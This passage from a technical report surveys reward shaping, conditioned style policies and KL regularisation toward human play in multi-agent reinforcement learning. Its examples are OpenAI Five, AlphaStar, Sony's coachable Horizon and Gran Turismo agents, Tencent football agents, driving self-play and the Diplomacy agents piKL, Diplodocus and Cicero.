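Research on language models gives another reason for caution about early comparisons. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that training methods that look better with little computing power can turn out worse with a lot. They could still forecast long runs from shorter ones by fitting a curve to each method's progress, leaving out the earliest part, where the fit was less stable. Forecasting the lane penalty's effect in a similar way would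 need longer runs with and without it.

A penalty for standing in the wrong place seems to have mattered more in a newer game. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a fighting game for two teams of five, in which a kill scores one point, or two if the victim dies in a strip at its own end of the map. Although the extra point already discourages hiding in the strip, teams learned to hide there until Hawili and colleagues added reward terms for the strip, including a penalty for standing in it. They noticed this while designing the reward, which is weaker evidence than paired runs would be.

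What the agents experience while stuck may explain the difference between the two games. Five Dota heroes in one lane still fight, earn gold and destroy towers, so they continue to improve at much of the game. A team that hides rarely fights, so it has little chance to learn that fighting would be worthwhile.

### Behaviour that OpenAI scripted

OpenAI wrote rules by hand for some behaviours instead of using rewards. Scripts decided which items a hero bought and kept ready for use, the order in which it improved its abilities, and where the team's courier, a unit that delivers items, went. Most of these scripts were left over from the start of the project, when the policy controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave it control of more.

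One of the scripts assigned the role of buying items that benefit the whole team, such as wards, which reveal parts of the map. In human teams, the players who expect to end up with the least gold usually buy these items. OpenAI trained a small additional network to predict each hero's final rank in wealth within its team, and the script used the predictions to choose the buyers. The agents followed this human custom because a programmer had scripted it, so their games are not evidence that self-play discovers it.

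A script guarantees the intended behaviour with no reward weight to tune, because the policy can't override it. But scripted behaviour can't improve with training. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could have played better with fewer scripts, though they saw no need to remove the remaining scripts once the agent was superhuman. If the policy controls an action instead, the agent may quickly learn never to use it.

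Scripts also ran during real matches, whereas the lane penalty applied only in training. OpenAI randomly added, removed and swapped items in the scripted purchases during training so that the agents would meet opponents with different equipment.

Keeping heroes in their lanes would have been much harder to script than shopping. Where a hero stands depends on whether it is chasing, retreating, defending a tower or helping a teammate, so a script that kept it in its lane would have constantly overruled the policy. With a penalty, the hero could still leave when the expected reward for leaving exceeded the penalty.

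### Sharing rewards between teammates

The lane penalty fell only on the hero that left its lane, but whether a hero should leave often depends on what its teammates gain. OpenAI controlled how much the heroes cared about each other's rewards with a number it called team spirit, $\tau$. If hero $i$ earns an individual reward $\rho_i$, and $\bar\rho$ is the average over the five heroes, the reward it is trained on is

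$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

At $\tau = 0$ each hero keeps its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five receive the average.

Suppose hero A leaves its lane for 4 seconds to save hero B from dying. Compared with staying put, A loses 0.6 and B avoids a loss of 1, so the average gain is 0.08 per hero. Ignoring all other rewards, the five heroes receive:

| Team spirit | Hero A | Hero B | Heroes C, D and E |
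|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 each |
| 0.5 | −0.26 | 0.54 | 0.04 each |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 each |

The total is 0.4 in every row, but A only has a reason to help once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.88, so the same lane penalty can produce different behaviour depending on the team spirit. At $\tau = 1$, a hero bears only a fifth of its own penalty, or 0.03 per second, while every hero still receives the full 5 for a win. A hero would then have to spend 167 seconds out of lane to lose as much as it gains from a win, compared with 33 seconds if it bore the whole penalty.

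OpenAI ultimately wanted the heroes to play for the team, but it started with a low $\tau$ because a shared reward is noisy. If the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, then at $\tau = 1$ the teammates contribute twice as much variation to a hero's reward as its own actions do. At $\tau = 0.3$ they contribute about a sixth as much. An agent early in training learns more from a good attack at the lower setting, because its reward mostly reflects its own actions.

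The ablation of team spirit fits this explanation. At ratings below 125, agents with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and 0.5 was the best value at ratings of 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later in training, but these runs were too short to test that. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1. OpenAI also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the system. Its team spirit had only reached 0.8 when it was winning over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, so full sharing was evidently not necessary for that level of play.

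Team spirit has had mixed results elsewhere. *Megaverse* (2021) describes tests in several simulated environments, with team spirit rising from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. It improved performance in a task where agents build a tower together, but made no difference or hurt performance in all the other tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents that still learn separate roles when trained on a single collective reward, much like a team spirit of 1 from the start. So a gradual increase isn't always necessary, and sharing rewards seems most useful when the task requires cooperation.

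### Shaped reward and winning

OpenAI also did a small-scale run without the added rewards, in which the agents received a reward only for winning or losing. They reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the roughly 100 of a scripted bot that could beat beginners. This surprised Berner and colleagues. However, the agents needed far more games to reach the same level as those trained with the full reward.

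This run also had a horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the reward was not the only difference. The horizon probably had to be longer. A win 40 minutes away keeps about half its value with a one-hour horizon, but only about two millionths with a three-minute horizon, which leaves almost nothing to learn from at the start of a game.

The agents trained without the added rewards seemed to play the early game less well than those with the full reward, but they learned to coordinate fights near the end. This fits the earlier point that a reward at the end of a long game improves early moves only slowly. It also suggests that the added rewards were most useful in the early game, when lanes matter. But the run removed all of them at once, so it doesn't show how much any one of them contributed.

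Even for the fully trained agent, shaped reward was an imperfect guide to winning. While investigating a software problem, a member of the OpenAI team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The modified agent won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had missed the improvement. When they moved the same parameters in random directions, the agent always got worse, and they don't know why setting them to zero helped.

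A 55% win rate is a small improvement, smaller than the typical difference between two identical training runs. But the agent was already strong, and a designer who looked only at the reward would have missed the improvement.

Total reward can be an awkward measure of progress even without an opponent. In the Google DeepMind project *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents of different sizes on two single-player games. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and turned the results into Elo ratings. Unlike the average reward per game, the ratings rose predictably with computing power, so Zheng and colleagues could use small runs to forecast much larger ones.

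The 128 parameters were left over from an attempt to make the agents play in different styles. OpenAI briefly chose the team spirit of each training game at random from four values and gave that value to the policy as an input, hoping that the agents would explore both very selfish and very selfless games. The team soon decided that this wasn't helping and fixed the input at one value, but the parameters stayed in the network because the team's tools couldn't easily remove them. The trial was so brief that it remained unclear whether a single policy could have learned to play selfishly or selflessly on request.

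## Rewarding whichever strategy or style is requested

OpenAI Five's lane assignments worked as requests because the network received them as an input and a hero lost reward for ignoring them. Other researchers have used the same method to train conditioned policies that follow a much wider range of requests.

To train a conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, a program draws the request $z$ at random from a distribution $p(z)$ before each game. The network receives $z$ alongside its other observations, and the reward includes a term for following it. Training then maximises the return averaged over requests:

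$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t) + r_{\text{style}}(s_t,a_t;z)\big)\right]$$

The agent needs both the request as an input and a reward for following it. Suppose half the requests are for the top lane and half for the bottom, with a bonus of 1 for complying. If the network doesn't receive the request, either lane earns an average bonus of 0.5, so the bonus doesn't favour either one. If it receives the request but no bonus, training favours complying only if the requested lane happens to win more games. With both, the agent can earn the full bonus every time by complying.

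The value function has to receive $z$ too. A hero sent to a poor lane will earn less whatever it does there, and without $z$ the learning algorithm would attribute the shortfall to the hero's actions.

Adding a fixed behaviour term to the reward permanently changes which policy is best. If the policy is instead conditioned on a request, each request defines a separate problem. When the request is empty, the style reward is zero, so the best policy is the one that performs best at the task, provided the opponents stay the same. Training must also include empty requests, or the network's behaviour without a request will be unpredictable.

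### AlphaStar and human build orders

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's highest human league in 2019, used requests for particular strategies mainly to keep many strategies in use during training.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries flying units, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so it will give them up before it gets good with them. Using them well takes thousands of steps in the right order, which random exploration is very unlikely to produce.

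DeepMind therefore took its requests from human games. For each of 971,000 recorded games, it computed a statistic $z$ with two parts. The build order lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. Together they describe how a game opens and what it contains, but not where or when to attack.

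AlphaStar first learned to imitate the human players by predicting each action from the situation and $z$. DeepMind set $z$ to zero 10% of the time, so the network also learned to play without a request. The agents then improved by playing each other. They received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. They also received extra rewards, which Vinyals and colleagues call pseudo-rewards, for following a $z$ drawn at random from the human games.

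The pseudo-reward for the build order depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into another. Take a made-up request with five items instead of 20:

- Requested: pylon, gateway, gas extractor, cybernetics core, second base
- Built: pylon, pylon, gateway, gas extractor, cybernetics core

Deleting the extra pylon and adding the second base at the end turns the lower list into the upper one, so the edit distance is 2. A comparison position by position would find four mismatches, because the extra pylon moves everything after it one place later. Edit distance therefore stays small when the lists differ only slightly.

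For the cumulative statistics, DeepMind used the Hamming distance, which counts the entries on which two lists of equal length differ. If the human player used flying units and no turrets, and the agent used turrets and no flying units, the distance is 2. The order in which a player built things doesn't affect this distance.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%, so the agent often had no reward for following a given part of the request. Each type also had its own value function, separate from the one that predicted the winner. In the basic policy-gradient formula, adding up the separate advantages gives the same update as using a single advantage for the combined reward, so the split doesn't change the training objective. It presumably makes the predictions easier to learn, since the agent can follow a build order exactly and still lose.

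The agents that played people on the public ladder received no request, so they were free to choose their own strategy. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar's requests were therefore a training aid, much like OpenAI's lane assignments. DeepMind also used requests to make test opponents. It trained 17 agents, each with a fixed $z$ for a hand-picked strategy, such as early flying units. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on.

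To find out how much the human data helped, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents that used it in different ways. These smaller experiments used one map and one of StarCraft's three races for both players.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1400 |
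| The same, with $z$ and its pseudo-rewards | 1540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest bot included with StarCraft, which has a rating of 418 on this scale. A bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

The requests ($z$) added 140 points, compared with 380 for the KL penalty. But DeepMind added the components one after another, so the 140 points are $z$'s contribution with the penalty already in place. It might contribute more without the penalty, because both help preserve human strategies. The experiment also treats $z$ and its pseudo-rewards as one component. It measures only strength, so it doesn't show how closely the agents followed their requests.

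### Sony's coachable agents

In Sony's 2026 project on coachable agents, following the request is the goal. Capobianco and colleagues wanted users to choose how an agent plays after training has finished. They write the reward as

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i} \theta_i\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for style $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. (In this formula $\theta$ stands for the request, not for the network's parameters.) The network receives all the weights as inputs. A positive weight encourages a style, zero leaves the agent free, and a negative weight discourages the style.

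The agent for Horizon Forbidden West has 18 such weights. They cover melee combat with a spear, traps, six weapons, seven elemental effects such as fire and frost, and the removal of three kinds of machine part. The maximum weights differ widely. The Skykiller, an explosive spike thrower that does about three quarters of the agent's damage when nothing is requested, has a maximum of 0.3, while the Icestorm Boltblaster, which the agent otherwise hardly uses, has a maximum of 30.

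#### Choosing requests and reusing experience

Before each training fight, a program drew the request in one of three ways:

- In 87% of fights, it chose one style, gave it a random weight from its range and set the other 17 to zero.
- In 10%, it drew all 18 weights independently.
- In 3%, it set every weight to zero, so the agent practised without a request.

With 18 styles, each would be active in only about 5% of fights. Sony got more training data from each fight by relabelling, which means calculating the reward the same action would have earned under a different request. Suppose the agent deals 40 points of damage with its spear. The task reward is 0.03 per point of damage, or 1.2. If the request was for melee combat with a weight of 5, the agent earns another 200. If the request was for traps, it earns only the 1.2. Sony's program can calculate both rewards from the same recorded moment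 because the request affects the reward but not what the spear does to the machine.

Each time the learner trained on a recorded moment, it paired the moment with the original request and with four newly drawn ones. A moment from a melee fight could therefore teach the network that a spear attack is a poor choice when the user wants traps. This relabelling requires an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, such as the variant of soft actor-critic that Sony used. It doesn't fit easily with PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, because PPO learns from recent games played by nearly the same policy.

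Capobianco and colleagues tested these choices against the two most difficult machines, changing one choice at a time and training each version five times. Without relabelling, the win rate and style score both dropped significantly. Using one extra request instead of four also lowered the win rate, but by less.

Drawing all the weights independently in every fight also did much worse. The tests requested one style at a time, but an agent trained that way would almost never have seen such a request, because it would usually have had many styles active at once, some of them incompatible.

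More surprisingly, the agent also did worse if the active style always had the same weight in training, even though the test used that weight. Perhaps lower weights make a style easier to learn, because the agent can use a little of it without giving up the weapons it already knows.

#### How well the agent follows requests

The main test ran ten fights for each combination of five trained agents, 20 requests, 19 kinds of machine and three locations, for a total of 57,000 fights. The 20 requests were the 18 styles, an empty request and a request to avoid the Skykiller. Sony set the weight of the requested style to about 95% of its maximum.

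The agent followed requests for a particular weapon almost perfectly, with style scores from 0.98 to 1.00, and won 88% to 99% of its fights. When asked for melee combat, it had a style score of 0.90 and won 83%. Without a request, it won 99.8%.

The elemental styles scored between 0.41 for shock and 0.85 for frost. Part of the reason they weren't higher is that a perfect score is out of reach. Damage counts only while the machine is in the requested state, such as burning or stunned, and the damage the agent deals while bringing about that state usually doesn't count. When asked for shock, the agent dealt an average of 888 points of damage to stunned machines, about four times the 215 it dealt when it had no request.

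Sony also trained specialist agents, each on a single style. It chose three styles with relatively low win rates and two with low style scores, so these styles are not typical.

| Style | Style score: all styles / specialist | Win rate: all styles / specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 / 0.92 | 83% / 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 / 0.99 | 92% / 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 / 1.00 | 88% / 91% |
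| Shock | 0.41 / 0.56 | 99% / 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 / 0.34 | 96% / 65% |

The agent that learned every style had a win rate 3 percentage points lower than the specialists on the first three styles, but about 30 points higher on the last two. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles leads to more exploration and a better internal representation of the game. For example, a shock specialist has little reason to master weapons that don't stun, though it may need them to finish a fight.

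None of the five specialists trained on the task reward alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much learning the styles worsens the play of an agent that is given no request. That agent's win rate is 99.8%, so the effect can't be large in this game.

#### Choosing the trade-off after training

Because the network takes the weights as inputs, Sony could plot the trade-off between style and winning using one trained network. It raised a style's weight in equal steps and recorded the style score and win rate at each step. With a fixed behaviour term, each point on the curve would require training a separate agent. The fall in melee win rate mentioned earlier, from nearly 1.0 to 0.4, comes from one of these curves.

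That 0.4 is hard to reconcile with the 83% in the main test, which used a melee weight close to the maximum. The curve may cover machines that are harder than the average of all 19. Its shape matters more than its exact values, though the shape would also change with the enemy.

The published weights may explain why the drop can be so steep. At the maximum weight of 7.5, a point of spear damage earns about 250 times as much as a point of any other damage. An agent that safely finishes off a wounded machine with arrows therefore gives up a lot of reward. The penalty for dying is 500, but if all the rewards are on the same scale, 67 points of spear damage offset it, and the machines have 2,747 points of health on average. The task reward contains no separate bonus for winning.

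#### Changing and combining requests

Although the request stayed the same throughout each training fight, Sony found that users could change it mid-fight. The researchers switched the request from one weapon to another when the machine's health fell below half. The agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, to select the new weapon, across all pairs of weapons and all machines. The win rate and the style score both stayed close to 1.

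This probably works because the network has only a short memory. It receives the current situation, a brief history and the request, so the situation halfway through a crossbow fight isn't very different from one halfway through a bow fight. An agent with a longer memory, such as OpenAI Five, might need practice with requests that change. Sony's test covered only weapons, and changing a plan may take longer than changing a weapon.

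The agent could also combine some requests, although it had almost never trained with exactly two styles active. Sony requested a weapon or traps together with an element they can produce, such as a bow with fire arrows. The requested weapon or traps did more damage than any other in 15 of 16 combinations, and the requested element did more than any other element in 12. In the remaining cases, they ranked second.

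#### Requests other than weights

A request can also be a distance instead of a weight. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Sony let users set the minimum gap between the agent's car and other cars, up to 2 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways. The reward function penalised the agent whenever the gap was smaller than requested.

With smaller sideways gaps, cars that started behind gained more places and cars that started in front lost fewer, but there were more collisions. The requested gap thus controls what drivers would recognise as aggressiveness. It is also easier to understand than a reward weight, because the user can measure it directly.

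Sony used weights for tyre wear and fuel. The most economical settings let the car go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but made each lap 2 to 3 seconds slower. A negative weight on saving tyres made the agent drift through corners.

### When the opponents have requests too

In Sony's main tests, the agent fought the machines in Horizon Forbidden West rather than opponents trained through self-play. The game's own programming controls these machines, and they don't learn to counter an agent that fights only with a spear. Self-play opponents adapt to the agents they face, and may also be asked to use a particular strategy or style.

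Rock-paper-scissors illustrates one consequence, which is derived here rather than shown by experiment. Suppose a player is asked to play rock in a quarter of cases, with a bonus so large that it always complies. Otherwise it chooses freely, and its opponent can't tell which case applies. At equilibrium, players must choose each throw a third of the time across both cases, since otherwise a free player could do better by changing its mix.

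Rock throws by players with the request already make up 25% of all throws. The free players supply only the remaining 8.3 percentage points of rock's share, so they throw rock 11% of the time, and paper and scissors 44% of the time each.

If the designer now drops the request, the agents still play rock only 11% of the time, and no other agents play extra rock to compensate. A newcomer who always plays scissors gains 0.444 − 0.111 = 0.33 per game. So an agent trained with requests can play differently from one trained without them, even when it has no request.

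The problem disappears if the designer requests each throw equally often during training, because the free players then have no imbalance to correct. In a larger game, the designer can't easily know which mix of requests is harmless. Drawing requests from human games, as AlphaStar does, seems sensible for an agent that will later play humans.

The requested behaviour may also look stronger in training than it turns out to be. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent told to play rock breaks even against opponents who can't anticipate the request. But if a user asks for rock every time, an opponent who notices will play paper and win every game.

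#### Football tactics

In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, a Tencent project, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a conditioned policy that controls the four outfield players of a five-a-side team in a football simulation. Each request has settings for ten behaviours, including scoring, not conceding, passing, the distance between teammates and how far forward the team plays. Most of the settings range from 0 to 1. The policy trained first against the simulation's built-in opponent and then through self-play.

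Ten behaviours allow a huge number of combinations, and many of them lead to no recognisable style. Instead of drawing each setting uniformly, Sun and colleagues favoured values at which the agent already acted more decisively. They measured this by the entropy $H$ of its action probabilities, which is high when many actions are about equally likely and low when one dominates. The probability of drawing a value $\omega_i$ for setting $i$ is

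$$P(\omega_i) \propto e^{H_{\max} - H(\omega_i)}$$

where $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy for any value of that setting. If the entropy is 1.5 at one value and 2.5 at another, the agent practises with the first about 2.7 times as often.

In matches where both sides had random settings, agents trained this way reached an Elo rating of 1142, compared with 1029 for agents trained on uniformly sampled settings. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 66%, counting a draw as half a win. The method tended to choose high values for scoring and for not conceding, so part of the gain may come from practising the styles that win matches.

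To measure adherence, Sun and colleagues moved one setting at a time to 0 or 1 and kept the others at a fixed baseline. Each version played 1,000 matches against the same opponent, which had random settings.

| Setting changed from 0 to 1 | Effect per match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Goals scored rise from 1.4 to 3.6 | 34% to 59% |
| Avoiding goals against | Goals conceded fall from 10.9 to 1.0 | 22% to 54% |
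| Passing | Passes rise from 131 to 150 | 50% to 47% |
| Distance between teammates | Passes fall from 163 to 118 | 50% to 33% |
| Playing further forward | Goals conceded rise from 1.1 to 8.5 | 28% to 31% |

All five settings change the agent's play in the expected direction, but the most direct setting isn't always the most effective. Keeping teammates close together produced 163 passes, compared with 150 from the highest passing setting, because short passes are easier. A user who wants more passing may do better to ask for a compact team.

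Some settings work badly at both extremes. A team that stays far back scores little, and a team that plays far forward concedes eight or nine goals, so each wins only about 30% of its matches. Raising the reward for winning from 0 to 1 increased the win rate from 53% to 57%, which is barely more than chance variation over 1,000 matches. The agent was presumably already trying to win, because it was rewarded for scoring and for not conceding.

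Tencent also added a language model that turns a sentence about tactics into values for the settings. Sun and colleagues tested it with six tactics, again giving the opponent random settings. Instructions for tiki-taka, a style built on short passes, led to the most passes and possession. Instructions to park the bus, or pack the defence, led to many draws. All-out attack won less often than a more moderate attacking tactic because it conceded more goals.

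An instruction in words can fail because the language model may produce the wrong values or because the agent may not follow them. Most of the example values used to train the language model came from other language models, and people checked only a sample. A low error on those examples therefore shows that its values for a style such as tiki-taka are close to those another model would produce, but a coach might choose different ones.

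#### Cautious and aggressive drivers

In driving, self-play has used requests to make the traffic more varied. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a policy that controls every vehicle in a simulated scene. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and other aspects of driving:

$$R_i = \sum_j c_i^j R^j$$

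At the start of each episode, every vehicle $i$ receives its own random reward weights $c_i$, which are also an input to its network. The higher a vehicle's weight on collisions, the more cautiously it should drive.

Sony's formula keeps the task reward fixed and adds styles to it. Here the weights apply to the task itself, so a driver given a very low weight on collisions isn't really performing the same task in another style. For a real car, the designer would have to limit which requests are allowed.

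Giving each vehicle different weights also addresses a weakness of self-play described earlier, that copies of an agent share its habits. A cautious driver meets aggressive ones, even though the same network controls them all. In Sony's work on aggressiveness in Gran Turismo, by contrast, every car in a training race had the same requested gaps.

Rowe and colleagues then trained a second network to drive from camera images by copying the first one's planned routes. They gave it the same reward weights as input, because otherwise it would have had to copy cautious driving in one scene and aggressive driving in the next with nothing to indicate which style was wanted.

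Rowe and colleagues adapted this network to real camera images and tested it in a realistic simulator built from recorded street scenes. It achieved a driving score of 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design trained to imitate human drivers. When it hit something, its average speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the other network. They attribute this to more cautious driving, but because the test compared two training methods, it doesn't show whether the car drives more cautiously when someone asks it to.

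## Keeping the agent close to a reference policy

Some behaviour is easier to show than to write down as a reward. A designer who wants cars to drive as people do would have to specify how closely to follow, when to yield, how hard to brake, and much else. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system, needed nine individually tuned reward terms. A designer can instead collect examples of people doing the task, train a reference policy $\tau$ to imitate them, and penalise the self-play agent for departing from $\tau$.

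The reference usually comes from behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict human actions, as AlphaStar's did. The designer then freezes the network and measures the agent's departure from it by the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

This is zero when the two policies are the same. It becomes large when the agent often takes actions that the reference considers unlikely.

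### How the penalty changes a choice

Suppose the agent faces a single decision in which action $a$ has the value $u(a)$. It maximises its expected value minus the penalty:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) - \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the agent can only make one action more likely by making another less likely. At the maximum no such shift helps, which means that the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ is the same number $c$ for every action:

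$$u(a) - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda = c$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$ times a factor that doesn't depend on the action. That factor only scales the probabilities to add up to 1, so

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent takes the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a number that grows with the action's value, $u(a)$. In a longer game, $u(a)$ is the expected return after the action.

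Suppose people choose a conventional action, worth 0.5, 90% of the time and an alternative, worth 0.6, 10% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the alternative's extra 0.1 multiplies its odds by $e^{0.1/0.2} = 1.65$, and the agent still chooses the conventional action 84.5% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the multiplier is 7.4 and the conventional action's share is 54.9%. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the share is 0.04%. A fairly small change in $\lambda$ can turn an agent that usually acts as people do into one that almost never follows the convention. The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

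The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and some systems penalise $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ instead. The same method then gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\mu - u(a)}$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This table compares the two penalties on the same example.

| $\lambda$ | Conventional action under $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ | Conventional action under $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ |
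|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| 0.05 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 8.9% |

The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ goes to infinity as the agent's probability of any action that people use goes to zero, so the agent keeps some probability on every such action. It does not directly penalize actions that people never take. With $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, the agent can drop human habits with little penalty, but taking an action with a reference probability of zero incurs an infinite penalty, however good the action is.

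### Settling on the human convention

In self-play the values aren't fixed, because they depend on what the other agents do. We can derive the consequences for the lever game from the start of this report, though this is not an experimental result. Suppose people pick the 0.9 lever 91% of the time and each of the nine 1-point levers 1% of the time, and two agents play together with a $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ penalty.

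If both agents start out playing like people, a 1-point lever has an expected value of only 0.01, because the partner almost never picks it. The 0.9 lever is worth 0.82, so they stay with it even if $\lambda$ is tiny. But if they have already settled on a 1-point lever, that lever is worth about 1 and the human one almost nothing. At $\lambda = 0.1$, they then pick the human lever less than 1% of the time and keep their own convention. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty outweighs the difference in value, and they return to the human lever.

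A weak penalty can keep agents at a human convention they already follow, but bringing them back to one they have left takes a stronger penalty. Without any penalty, even agents that start from human play may drift away from it, as the Diplomacy experiments show.

### The Diplomacy agents

DORA, as described earlier, had probably learned conventions that people don't share. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also deals with the opposite problem, which is that networks that only imitate experts play much worse than the experts because they copy moves without the planning behind them.

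Their solution for Diplomacy, piKL, applies the penalty while the agent is choosing a move. On each turn an imitation network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, and a second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good each combination would be. The players in this small simulated game then adjust to one another over many rounds. In round $t$, each player chooses

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

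where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average value of the action against what the others have done so far. The temperature $\kappa$ shrinks as the rounds go on, and at zero the formula becomes $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the result derived above.

Jacob and colleagues measured the agent's strength by its score against six copies of the imitation network, and its human likeness by how often its preferred orders matched those of people in 226 games it hadn't seen. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted people as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted people about 6% better. The small penalty presumably raised the score because it made the agent plan for what its human-like opponents would really do.

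Jacob and colleagues found something similar in chess and Go. The usual tree search in those games behaves much as if it had a $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ penalty, so they could tune the penalty's strength. For chess players rated around 1900, the best setting raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, while weaker regularisation lowered it to 52.4%. The exact form of the penalty wasn't critical in their experiments.

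#### Diplodocus

piKL searched with networks trained on human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* brought the penalty into self-play training, in an agent called Diplodocus. On every turn of every training game, the program computes a regularised equilibrium. One network learns to predict the equilibrium moves and another learns to predict the value of the position, while the human reference stays fixed throughout.

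Diplodocus also replaces the single $\lambda$ with a range. During planning, each simulated player draws its $\lambda$ at random, so some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their own interests. When choosing its own move, the agent uses 0.01 on the first turn, which gives more varied and more human openings, and 0.0001 on every later turn. The lower value leaves it almost free to exploit the other players, whom it models as playing roughly like people.

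The researchers tested it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. An average player scores 14.3%, a seventh of the total.

| Agent | Other players during training | Score in a pool of agents | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies with a human penalty, $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% |
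| Diplodocus-Low | Copies with a human penalty, $\lambda$ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Near-exact imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | Copies without a penalty or human data | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The standard errors against people are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be. The results also don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

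BRBot also learned against human-like opponents, but those opponents made all the mistakes of the imitation network, and an agent can learn to rely on blunders that real people seldom make. Copies that a penalty keeps near human play still avoid the worst moves. This explanation fits the clearer gap in the pool of agents, 28–29% against 18%.

Another agent, DNVI, started self-play from the human imitation networks but had no penalty afterwards. It scored only 15% in the pool. It also predicted human moves less accurately as training went on, so starting from human play was evidently not enough to keep the agent close to it.

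#### Cicero

Later in 2022, researchers at Meta extended this work to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Their agent Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. It infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from conversation and writes messages that further its own plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Because Cicero could also negotiate, its score is weak evidence of how much any penalty for unusual moves contributed.

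### Driving with a large reference model

Driving has replaced Diplomacy as the main test of the method. The task reward is simple (reach the destination, don't crash, stay on the road), but cars trained only on this reward accelerate hard and squeeze through narrow gaps. Recorded traffic is plentiful, and both projects described here use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains about 500,000 nine-second scenes.

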